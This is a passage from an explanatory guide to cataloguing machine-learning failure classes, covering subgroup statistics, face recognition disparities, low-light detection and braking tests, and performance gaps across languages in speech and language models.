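Suppose the hospital compares each of 40 slices with the rest of the patients, and reports every difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Even if the program works equally well for everyone, the hospital should expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, here 40, so the drop in each slice is significant only if its probability under chance is below 0.125%. The drop for the over-85s easily meets this threshold. If the model were no worse on them than on the rest, 24 or more errors out of 200 would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. Holm's correction is a little more lenient. It ranks the results from least to most likely under chance, compares the least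 likely with 5% ÷ 40, the next with 5% ÷ 39 and so on, and stops at the first result that isn't significant.

However, corrections make real gaps easier to overlook. The lung study made 54 comparisons between subgroups, and 13 were significant after Holm's correction. The model detected the disease in 74% of the men who had it and 65% of the women, but this difference narrowly missed significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.052 against a threshold of 0.05. The study also tested whether subgroups differed by no more than five percentage points, and could not show this for any of the 54 comparisons. A result of "no significant difference" is therefore a poor reason to leave a group out of a catalogue. The difference between men and women could be anything from 0 to 17 points, so it belongs on a list of candidates to test on more patients.

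Combining factors makes the shortage of data worse. If the hospital splits its 200 over-85s by sex and by three parts of the body, each group has about 33 patients. If the program is right about 29 of 33, which is again 88%, the interval runs from 73% to 95%. A gap that was clear among 200 patients could now be due to chance.

### Gender Shades and crossed groups

*Gender Shades* showed that crossing factors can be worth the loss of precision. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and skin types differed widely between the African and European countries. They then tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. The table shows the share of faces each product labelled wrongly.

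| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Looking at one factor at a time would have been misleading. Face++ misclassified about 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but "darker skin" would be a poor entry in its list of failure classes, because nearly all of those errors were on women and it did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men.

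These figures are out of date. *Actionable Auditing* found that all three companies released new versions within seven months, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower.

### Hidden subclasses

A tester would think to label skin type and sex, but other subgroups lie unrecognised inside a single diagnosis. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied such groups. A radiologist discovered the reliance on chest drains while reviewing the errors of a model trained on a public collection of chest X-rays. The researchers then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not.

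AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The model for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 on lungs with a drain and 0.77 on lungs without one. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients who had already been treated.

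A hip-fracture model from the same study also missed a larger share of cases in some subgroups, though there was no misleading clue like the drain. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 in a less common position.

Labelling subclasses takes a specialist's time, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a simple clustering program. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the images in a high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. This difference would have given a reviewer a strong hint that the model did worse on images without a drain. On X-rays of arms and legs, the clusters barely separated the weak group from the others.

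Finding unrecorded subgroups is an open problem. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospital records often omit the technical properties of an image that degrade performance. Clustering may miss them too, because the clusters come from the network's own representation of the image, and the network is trained to ignore such properties. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a method for finding subgroups when records are incomplete, and notes that many techniques for improving a model's performance on its worst group assume the groups are already known.

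### Breast screening: a large study with small groups

Even a large trial can have too few cases to measure a performance drop in most subgroups. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared screening with and without AI for 45,602 women, and found no notable differences across subgroups defined by age, ethnicity, deprivation, breast density, type of screen and make of X-ray machine. But 25 of its 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 cancers. Of the 35 cancers among women X-rayed on Siemens machines, the arm with AI found two fewer than the human arm. This is a difference of 5.7 percentage points, with an interval from 14.3 points fewer to no difference. The study supports the claim that AI did not do much worse overall, but does not establish this for women X-rayed on Siemens machines.

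*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* required in advance that the data for each subgroup rule out the AI being more than five percentage points worse than the first human reader. Two subgroups failed this standard on the share of cancers found. One was women from the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, although the share the AI found in this group was seven points higher than the human reader's. The interval for that difference ran from 10 points worse to 24 points better, because there were few cancers among the group's 2,192 women. A catalogue should record this failure as a lack of evidence instead of as a weakness of the AI.

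### Why misses and false positives fall on different groups

A face-search system scores how alike two photographs are. If pairs of photographs from one group score higher than pairs from another, whether or not they show the same person, the higher-scoring group will have more false positives and fewer misses at any single threshold. A system usually cannot adjust its threshold for each person, because it has no information about who is in the photograph.

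The two errors also have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes group differences in misses largely to photography, such as poor lighting or a camera at the wrong height for very tall people. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, when an algorithm mistakes two people with similar faces for the same person, possibly because its training data included too few people from their group.

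NIST's search tests use about 858,000 good visa-style photographs to search a database of about 728,000 poorer ones from border crossings. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for eastern European women who are not in the database return a false match. At that setting, one algorithm's rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, so roughly 40% of these searches returned the wrong person. Another algorithm's rate for every group was within three times its rate for eastern European women.

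*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a more recent talk by a NIST scientist, reports that searches for East Asian women who were not in the database returned a false positive 1 time in 16, against about 1 in 1,300 for eastern European men. Women tend to have more false positives, but misses followed a different pattern. Ten years after young teenagers were added to a database, one algorithm failed to find 22.3% of the males and 15.5% of the females, although at other ages men were easier to recognise than women. NIST finds that differences in false positives are generally much larger than differences in misses, so a catalogue that gives only miss rates may leave out the larger problem.

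### The model, the labels or the mix of cases

A developer may attribute a performance gap to worse labels or harder cases in the subgroup rather than to a fault in the model, and either explanation can be correct.

Wrong labels can make a model seem to perform worse on a subgroup than it does, or hide a real drop. A radiologist who checked the X-rays of arms and legs found that only 60% of the joints with degenerative disease had been labelled "abnormal" rather than "normal", compared with 92% of the fractures. The model trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.76 for degenerative disease and 0.91 overall. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. A model trained on such labels can learn to overlook worn joints, and if the test set has the same errors, correctly finding a worn joint would count as a mistake. To check for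 label errors, an expert who doesn't know the model's predictions should relabel a sample of cases from each group, including some that the model apparently got right.

The mix of cases affects precision most, because precision depends on the base rate. In the lung study, precision was 13 percentage points higher for men than for women, but 57% of the men's X-rays came from patients with the disease, compared with 43% of the women's. If a model detected 70% of diseased patients and wrongly flagged 20% of healthy ones in both sexes, its precision would be 82% for men and 72% for women. The difference in base rates alone could therefore account for most of the 13 points.

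In face search, the mix of people in the database has a similar effect. NIST's database contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had over three times as many chances of hitting a similar face. Dividing each false positive rate by the size of the group, as NIST does, cuts the 200-fold difference between their rates to roughly 60-fold. The correction can also widen a gap. In another NIST example, West African women had 19 times the false positive rate of eastern European women, but the database held only 10,675 of them, so the correction raises the difference to about 50-fold. The correction is approximate and fails for algorithms that do not compare the search photograph with every face in turn.

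Holding the cases constant gives the best evidence that the model is responsible for the drop. NIST runs every algorithm on the same photographs, so the difference between a 200-fold gap and a threefold one must come from the algorithms. The breast screening studies compared AI with human readers, who should also do worse in a group whose cancers are harder to see.

The European parliaments' photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the gap in error rates. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans, whose photographs were of consistently good quality and who had the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The sample included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so by the rule of three their error rate could be as high as 11%, but that is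 less than half of 23.8%. Photo quality therefore cannot explain most of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru add that skin tone itself may not be the cause, since it may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

Critics have also faulted NIST for using better photographs than real-world cameras take. NIST replies that large differences in false positives appear even in good photographs, and that poor photographs may increase or reduce these differences, depending on the algorithm. This is a good argument against blaming the gap on bad photographs, but a shop would still have to measure how large the gap is on its own cameras.

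The causes also call for different entries. If the labels are wrong, there may be nothing to record. If the cases are harder, the people affected still get more wrong answers, but the group's name may be the wrong description of the failure class. Suppose the hospital finds that many of its over-85s could not stand and had their X-rays taken in bed, with a portable machine. It splits the results by machine:

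| | Portable machine | Fixed machine | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 85 | 101 of 120 (84%) | 75 of 80 (94%) | 176 of 200 (88%) |
| Everyone else | 833 of 980 (85%) | 8,491 of 8,820 (96%) | 9,324 of 9,800 (95%) |

On the same type of machine, the program does almost as well for the over-85s as for everyone else, and the remaining differences could be chance. "X-rays from portable machines" is therefore a better entry than "patients over 85". It covers 1,100 patients instead of 200, including 980 younger ones whose doctors would otherwise get no warning. The entry should still mention that over-85s are six times as likely as other patients to have their X-rays taken this way, because they will face errors more often until somebody fixes the program.

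## Documenting low-light and other image-quality failures

Poor light can make a model fail on anyone, as can images from a portable X-ray machine, and it affects almost every system that uses a camera. A warning that a product "may perform poorly in low light" is better than nothing, but a warehouse manager cannot tell from it whether the lamps in a particular aisle are bright enough. A useful entry gives the error rate at measured light levels and the level below which nobody should rely on the system.

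### What darkness does to an image

A camera sensor counts photons, the particles of light, and the count varies at random. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the typical variation is √N, so the noise is 1/√N of the signal. With 10,000 photons per pixel the noise is 1%, and with 100 photons it is 10%. The sensor's electronics also add some noise, which matters more when the signal is small. Software that smooths out this noise also blurs fine detail, such as the edge of a sleeve.

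A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. In a thirtieth of a second, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves nearly 5 cm, and a car at 40 km/h moves 37 cm. Low light also reduces contrast, because a dark coat and a dark road may differ by only a few photons per pixel, which is less than the noise.

Automatic exposure can worsen image quality for people with darker skin. The camera usually sets exposure for the whole picture, so a bright lamp or window in view leaves everything else darker. Suppose a lighter-skinned face sends 100 photons to each pixel, and a darker-skinned face, which reflects less light, sends 25. The noise is then 10% of the signal for the first face and 20% for the second. A longer exposure would reduce the noise in the second face but might turn the lamp, or even the first face, into a white patch.

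Training data is another cause. People take most photographs in good light, so a model may have learned from very few night images. Adding more of them can help, but it cannot restore detail that the sensor never recorded.

Fog, glare and a dirty lens can ruin contrast even in bright daylight. They need entries separate from low light, with their own measures of severity, because a light meter would not detect them.

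### Miss rate against light level

Lux is the standard unit for the light falling on a surface. Offices typically have 300 to 500 lux, while a full moon gives less than one. Suppose the developer of the forklift camera photographs each of 400 people in an aisle at six light levels, then runs the detector on the photos at the threshold the product will use.

| Light at the person | People missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
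|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 12 | 3.0% | 1.7–5.2% |
| 50 lux | 14 | 3.5% | 2.1–5.8% |
| 20 lux | 22 | 5.5% | 3.7–8.2% |
| 10 lux | 34 | 8.5% | 6.1–11.6% |
| 5 lux | 76 | 19% | 15–23% |
| 2 lux | 168 | 42% | 37–47% |

If the developer has decided that the camera may miss at most 10% of people, the limit should be 20 lux, the lowest level at which the whole interval is below 10%. The measured miss rate at 10 lux looks acceptable, but the true rate could be as high as 11.6%. The entry could read: "Misses 3% of people at 200 lux, 5.5% at 20 lux and 19% at 5 lux. Do not rely on the camera when the light at the person is below 20 lux." The manager can check the aisles with a cheap light meter, then add lamps to the dark ones or keep the forklifts out of them.

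Sorting the images into "day" and "night" would have lost most of this information. If the team had pooled the four darkest levels as "night", it would have reported a miss rate of 19%, which is much too high for an aisle at 20 lux and much too low for one at 2 lux.

Where the team measures light matters because a lamp above the forklift may light the area near the camera well but the far end of the aisle poorly. A person standing in front of a bright doorway can be hard to detect even at 200 lux, so the team should test backlighting separately. It should also plot false alarms against light level, since image noise can produce shapes that the detector mistakes for people.

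### Three ways to obtain the curve

Photographing the same scene at each light level keeps the person, clothing and pose constant, which makes small differences easier to detect. In the example, the camera missed 12 more people at 10 lux than at 20. If each light level had been tested on a separate group of 400 people, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. But suppose the same people were photographed at both levels, and the camera found 15 of them only at 20 lux and three only at 10. If the light made no difference, each of those 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

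Paired scenes have to be staged, while recordings from real night shifts include things nobody would think to stage, such as another forklift's headlights reflected in a wet floor. However, night shifts differ from day shifts in more than light. Workers may wear different clothes or be more tired, and a simple comparison of day and night recordings would mix these effects with the effect of light. The recordings also seldom come with a light reading. The exposure settings stored with many images allow a rough estimate, but once the camera has reached its longest exposure and highest amplification, the settings are the same for a dim aisle and a pitch-dark one.

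The cheapest way to test a model in low light is to darken daytime images with software, but the results can be badly wrong. Dividing every pixel value by 100 makes a picture look dark while leaving the noise at, say, 1% of the signal. A real picture taken with a hundredth of the light would have noise of at least 10%, and perhaps motion blur, so the model may do far better on the darkened pictures than it would at night. It may also do worse, because a real camera would lengthen its exposure and produce a brighter picture.

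A more realistic simulation starts from raw sensor data, adds the right amount of noise, and then applies the camera's processing. The team should still compare the simulated curve with some paired scenes and mark in the entry which figures come from simulation.

### Night tests of automatic braking

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025), a study for the IIHS, reports a short curve of this kind for three small SUVs from 2023. The cars approached a dummy on a pedestrian crossing at 40 km/h with their headlights dipped. The lighting at the crossing averaged 0, 10 or 20 lux, measured 1.5 metres above the ground. The US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux for crossings. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips at the joints. Such strips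 help human drivers recognise a walking person.

The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in 2% of its runs, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. All three use cameras to detect pedestrians, so failure at night is not inevitable for a car with cameras. The table shows how much the Mazda slowed on average before impact. An average below 100% means it hit the dummy in at least one run.

| Dummy's clothing | 0 lux | 10 lux | 20 lux |
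|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In white clothing the figure averaged 34% and hardly changed with the light. Better lighting at the crossing therefore helped the Mazda greatly when the dummy wore plain black, but not at all when it wore reflective strips. Averaging the results over all outfits would show a modest improvement with light and hide the fact that the car never slowed down for the dummy in reflective strips.

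The Honda did not slow for the dummy in black on an unlit crossing. It slowed for black or white clothing at 10 and 20 lux, but never for the reflective jacket or the strips at any light level. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may treat strips on black clothing as separate fragments instead of a human figure. They add that strips on fluorescent fabric, which road workers wear, might not have this effect. AAA's results for the Accord and the Malibu conflict on this question.

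The headlight setting also affected how much the cars slowed. On an unlit crossing, the Mazda slowed by 68% for the dummy in black with full beams, compared with 30% with dipped beams. The Honda slowed by 40% with full beams and did not slow at all with dipped beams. An entry for night driving should therefore state the headlight setting, the light level and the clothing.

The experiment was small, with at most six runs for each combination of clothing and light, and the researchers did no significance tests. The Mazda's failure to respond to the strips is convincing because it recurred at all three light levels. The rise from 53% to 62% with the jacket could easily be due to chance.

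### Tesla and the detection of poor visibility

A minimum light or visibility level protects people only if somebody notices when conditions fall below it. A driver cannot measure light levels while driving, so the car must detect when its camera images have deteriorated and warn the driver in time.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision, fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it in time. In mid-2021 Tesla began replacing a combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone, and introduced software to detect degraded visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes, and had identified nine by March 2026,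 one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and will examine six more incidents. Tesla had started work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

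An error rate cannot be calculated from the nine crashes alone. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The number of safe journeys is also missing. NHTSA has since asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but calculating a crash rate for fog would require the mileage driven in fog.

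That request is in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July. The letter concerns conditions that the car cannot clear, such as glare, fog and airborne dust. A footnote adds that headlights may clear darkness, so the inquiry should not be cited as evidence of a general failure at night. Several of the agency's questions would serve well as headings for a catalogue entry:

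- the maximum distance at which the system detects objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the severity of each condition;
- the time between the appearance of the condition, its recognition by the system and the alert to the driver;
- the conditions that the system cannot recognise;
- the numbers of correct and wrong outputs from the visibility software, and the threshold it uses.

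The software that detects poor visibility also misses some cases and raises false alarms. A warning that comes on in every light mist will annoy drivers, who may learn to ignore it, but one that comes on only in thick fog may be too late. NHTSA asked Tesla why it changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. It also asked what increase in other errors Tesla had accepted to reduce false braking in poor visibility.

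Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 answers to September 23. By early December 2026 the agency had announced neither a recall nor an end to the inquiry.

### Testing light and subgroup together

In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) tested how well services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google find faces in damaged images. They made 75 damaged copies of each of 66,662 photographs, using 15 kinds of damage at five severities. They counted an error whenever a service found a different number of faces in the copy than in the original. In a collection of video frames labeled for skin type and lighting, errors were about 25% more likely for people with darker skin and 60% more likely for people in dim light.

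Performance also depended on the type of damage. Microsoft's service had particular trouble with random noise, which Google's handled better. But on two of the four image collections, Microsoft's did better than the others on zoom blur, the streaking that appears when a lens zooms during the exposure. "Poor image quality" is therefore too vague an entry, as is "low light".

*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, added three academic models and used a measure that also accounts for where the model locates each face. Image damage affected results more for darker-skinned people in all six systems and for dimly lit people in five. But the difference between skin types fell to zero in dim light, so someone who tested only dim images would have missed it.

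This result is surprising, given what automatic exposure does to darker faces, and the method may partly explain it. Both studies treated the system's output on the undamaged image as the correct answer, so missing a darker-skinned face in both a dim original and its damaged copy would count as a success. The studies therefore measure how much the added damage changes the output, not the miss rate in dim light. The commercial results also date from May 2021, so they don't show how those services perform now.

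The opposite pattern is just as possible, and more dangerous, because the miss rates by light and by skin type can each look acceptable when viewed separately. Suppose a building's entry system must find each person's face at the door, and its operator tolerates a miss rate of up to 5%. The table shows misses over 10,000 arrivals.

| | Good light | Dim light | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 72 of 7,200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) | 88 of 8,000 (1.1%) |
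| Darker skin | 18 of 1,800 (1%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 48 of 2,000 (2.4%) |
| All | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 46 of 1,000 (4.6%) | 136 of 10,000 (1.4%) |

The system misses 4.6% of people in dim light and 2.4% of people with darker skin, so it would pass on both measures. But it misses 15% of darker-skinned people in dim light (interval 11% to 21%). Group results from well-lit images, such as those on Amazon's card for its face-matching service, cannot reveal this kind of problem.

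Testing combinations of light level and subgroup is easier than testing combinations of two subgroups, because a tester can photograph the same volunteer at every light level but cannot change a volunteer's age or skin type. With 200 volunteers from each group, the team can plot miss rate against light level separately for each group. If the miss rate stays within the limit down to 10 lux for lighter-skinned people but only down to 50 lux for darker-skinned people, the entry should give both curves and set the minimum light level at 50 lux for everyone, because anyone may come to the door.

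## Documenting failures in languages other than English

Languages can't be placed on a single scale, as warehouse aisles can by brightness. A speech recogniser may do well in Vietnamese and badly in Malay, and a chatbot may solve maths problems in Khmer but struggle with a Khmer news article. A warning that a product "may be less accurate in languages other than English" is therefore as vague as a warning about low light, and it is wrong for some languages.

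### Why models do worse in some languages

The most obvious cause of these failures is a shortage of training text. English makes up 41% of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, while Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, make up about 0.0001% each. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models by having them translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Translation quality rose with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.86. The number of speakers is a poorer guide to translation quality. Tagalog, for example, has roughly 80 million speakers, but much of the Philippine internet is in English.

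Speech models need transcribed recordings, which are scarcer still. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a speech recogniser that Meta built for more than 1,600 languages. The recogniser met the researchers' accuracy threshold in 90% of the languages with at least ten hours of training speech, but in only about a third of those with less.

Some scripts are also at a disadvantage before the text reaches the model. A program called a tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Developers derive the tokens from training text, so a common English word is often a single token, while a word in a rare script may break into many. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, compared the same sentences in 19 African languages. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median language took 1.9 times as many tokens as English, Amharic took 7.4 times as many, and text in N'Ko, a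 West African script, took 8.9 times as many. Developers charge by the token and limit how many tokens a model can take in at once. If a 100-page contract in English just fills that limit, only about 11 pages of the same contract would fit in N'Ko.

Newer tokenizers can greatly reduce this penalty. According to *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), Hindi took 4.8 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer but 1.6 times as many with GPT-4o's. Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English, took 1.3 to 1.4 times as many as English with either tokenizer.

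When speakers mix languages, software that expects only one may pick the wrong one. *LoASR-Bench* (2026) found that speech models often misidentified the language or wrote it in the wrong script. A model with plenty of training data in the standard language can still fail on dialects and accents, because their sounds and words differ from those it learned.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and when they do, they cover only a few widely used ones. A model's safeguards can therefore be weaker in some languages, even ones it writes fluently.

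### Word error rate

To measure speech recognition, a tester compares the software's transcript with one made by a person who knows the language. The word error rate is

(S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the software replaced with other words, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the human transcript.

Suppose a nurse says "take two tablets before breakfast and one tablet at night", and the software transcribes it as "take ten tablets before the breakfast and one tablet night". It has replaced "two" with "ten", left out "at" and added "the", which is three errors in ten words, or 30%. The last two errors are harmless, but the first could poison someone, so an entry should mention which words the software tends to get wrong as well as how many.

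Speech recognition software can have a word error rate above 100%, because each word it wrongly adds counts as an error and there is no limit to how many it can add. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) tested five versions of OpenAI's Whisper on Bambara, a language of Mali, and measured rates from 107% to 123%, which is worse than the 100% a blank transcript would score.

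Word error rates are hard to compare between languages that build words differently. A wrong letter counts as one error in one word in the Finnish "taloissani", but as one error in three words in its English translation, "in my houses". For Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words, testers usually count wrong characters instead.

### Speech recognition by dialect, language and recording

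*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020) is the best-known study of dialect, and it concerns English. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matching the recordings by length and by the speaker's age and sex. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless, 23% of the transcripts for Black speakers were useless, compared with 1.6% for white speakers.

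"Black speakers" was not the best name for this failure class, because speech recognition error rates differed between groups of Black speakers and tended to rise with the number of African American Vernacular English features in their speech. The median error rate for Black speakers was 38% in Princeville, North Carolina, but 20% in Rochester, New York, close to the 18% and 15% for white speakers at two sites in California. Koenecke and colleagues counted the dialect features in 150 recordings and found the most in Princeville and the fewest in Rochester. The gap between Black and white speakers was just as large when they said identical phrases, so pronunciation was a likelier cause than vocabulary or grammar. The figures describe products from 2020 or earlier, so they should not appear in a current catalogue.

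*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests current systems on conversations from YouTube, with natural background noise and some overlapping voices. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose systems did well in the test, so the table shows results for a competitor's product, Google's Chirp 3. The first column of figures comes from FLEURS, an older public test in which people read sentences aloud.

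| | Word error rate, read sentences | Word error rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 3.2% | 9.6% |
| Indonesian | 3.4% | 20.0% |
| Malay | 3.9% | 29.0% |
| Filipino | 6.6% | 28.2% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 17.5% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 14.2% | 42.7% |

The read-sentence results could mislead a buyer comparing the five Southeast Asian languages. On read sentences, Malay works almost as well as Vietnamese, and Thai is the weakest of the five. In conversation, Malay has three times the error rate of Vietnamese, and Thai comes second. For Egypt, the two columns may also differ in dialect, since people normally read Arabic aloud in the formal standard language.

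An entry labeled "Arabic" would be too broad for Chirp 3, whose error rate in conversation was 17% for Saudi speakers and 52% for Moroccan speakers. The label "languages other than English" would be worse, because the product's error rate on Scottish English was 31%, over three times its rate on Vietnamese.

The effect of an accent also depends on the product. Chirp 3 got 8% of words wrong in Indian English, while Microsoft's Azure got 33% wrong on the same recordings, so the gap must come from the software. The recordings of each accent come from different videos, so noise or subject matter may explain part of the difference between Scottish and Indian English.

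### Language models by language and task

Some developers publish scores by language. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives each model's score on a multiple-choice exam in 15 languages, as a percentage of that model's English score. All four models on the page reach at least 98% in Spanish. In Yoruba, the largest model, Claude Fable 5.2, reaches 98.5%, but the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, reaches only 87%. Weak performance in Yoruba is therefore a candidate for Haiku's catalogue of failures, but hardly for Fable's.

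Reporting a model's score in another language as a percentage of its English score understates the gap users experience. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly in English and scores 87% of that in another language, it answers only 78% correctly there, so its error rate more than doubles, from 10% to 22%. The scores also leave out questions that safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer. These make up to 1.7% of the total, which is larger than any of Fable's gaps. Anthropic ran the models at their highest effort setting, so customers who use a lower setting should repeat the test.

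The size of the gap also depends on the task. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested models in English and 12 Southeast Asian languages, mostly using professional translations. The table gives scores out of 100 for school maths and reading comprehension. The eight "low-resource" languages, for which little digital text exists, include Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Javanese.

| | Maths, English | Maths, low-resource | Reading, English | Reading, low-resource |
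|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 87.1 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 | 92.8 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2 | 36.2 | 71.9 | 37.9 |

The research took place at Google, which makes Gemini and Gemma, so the ranking of the models should be read with some caution. The drop in each model's own scores is more useful for a catalogue. The three strongest models lose about three points in maths and six to eight in reading, while Qwen, a small and older model, loses more than half its maths score.

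GPT-5.6 Luna's low reading scores have a different cause. The test required an exact quotation from the passage, and the model often paraphrased instead. This happened in English too, so it belongs in the catalogue as a failure to follow instructions.

Grouping languages by script does not work well either. Burmese, Khmer and Lao, each with its own script, had the lowest reading scores. But Gemma 3 27B scored only 69 in maths in Ilocano, a Philippine language that uses the Latin alphabet. Han and colleagues also found that models reasoned better when told to think in English than in the user's language. The developer of a Khmer homework helper could try this. The entry should say which language the instructions were in.

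Longer tasks may widen the gap. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested agents on multi-step tasks in English and ten other languages, allowing three attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.7's completion rate was 9.1 percentage points lower in the other languages. A model can also write a language well without knowing its rules. Burkert and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and the best model's answers had a correlation of only 0.36 with the correct ones. Most of the mistakes were ungrammatical sentences that the models accepted. The linguists had picked sentences that current models found hard, so models should do better at ordinary proofreading, but a publisher should not rely on such a model to check Finnish.

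### The safety institutes' joint test

Government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English. On requests for private information, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. A public entry only needs to say that safeguards may be weaker in some languages, because the details would mainly help people trying to get around them.

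Both models are now old, and the result about grading is more lasting. A third language model graded every response, and people who knew the language checked its grades. They disagreed with its grades on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu and 8.3% of the French, but on no more than 5% in each of four other languages, including Swahili and Malay. In a typical disagreement, the response opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the grading model accepted it because of the warning.

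The grader did worse in Japanese than in Swahili, which is surprising because Swahili has far less text online. The human graders may partly explain this, since each institute checked its own languages, often with only a few people, and some may have been stricter than others. Whatever the cause, if a grader is wrong about 19% of responses in one language and 5% in another, a difference of a few points between the two languages may come entirely from the grading. For their next joint test, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the institutes used two grading models and had people record more about the quality of each response.

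### How translated tests mislead

Most tests in languages other than English began as English tests. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that 56% of their datasets, counting each language separately, were translations.

Translating a test question can change its meaning. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. A Slovenian translation of a maths problem changed feet to metres, which spoiled the calculation. A question about stopping distance became one about stopping time in Danish. In French, the answer "wrong" in a question about morals became "faux", which means factually false. In each case, a model solved the English version but failed the translation.

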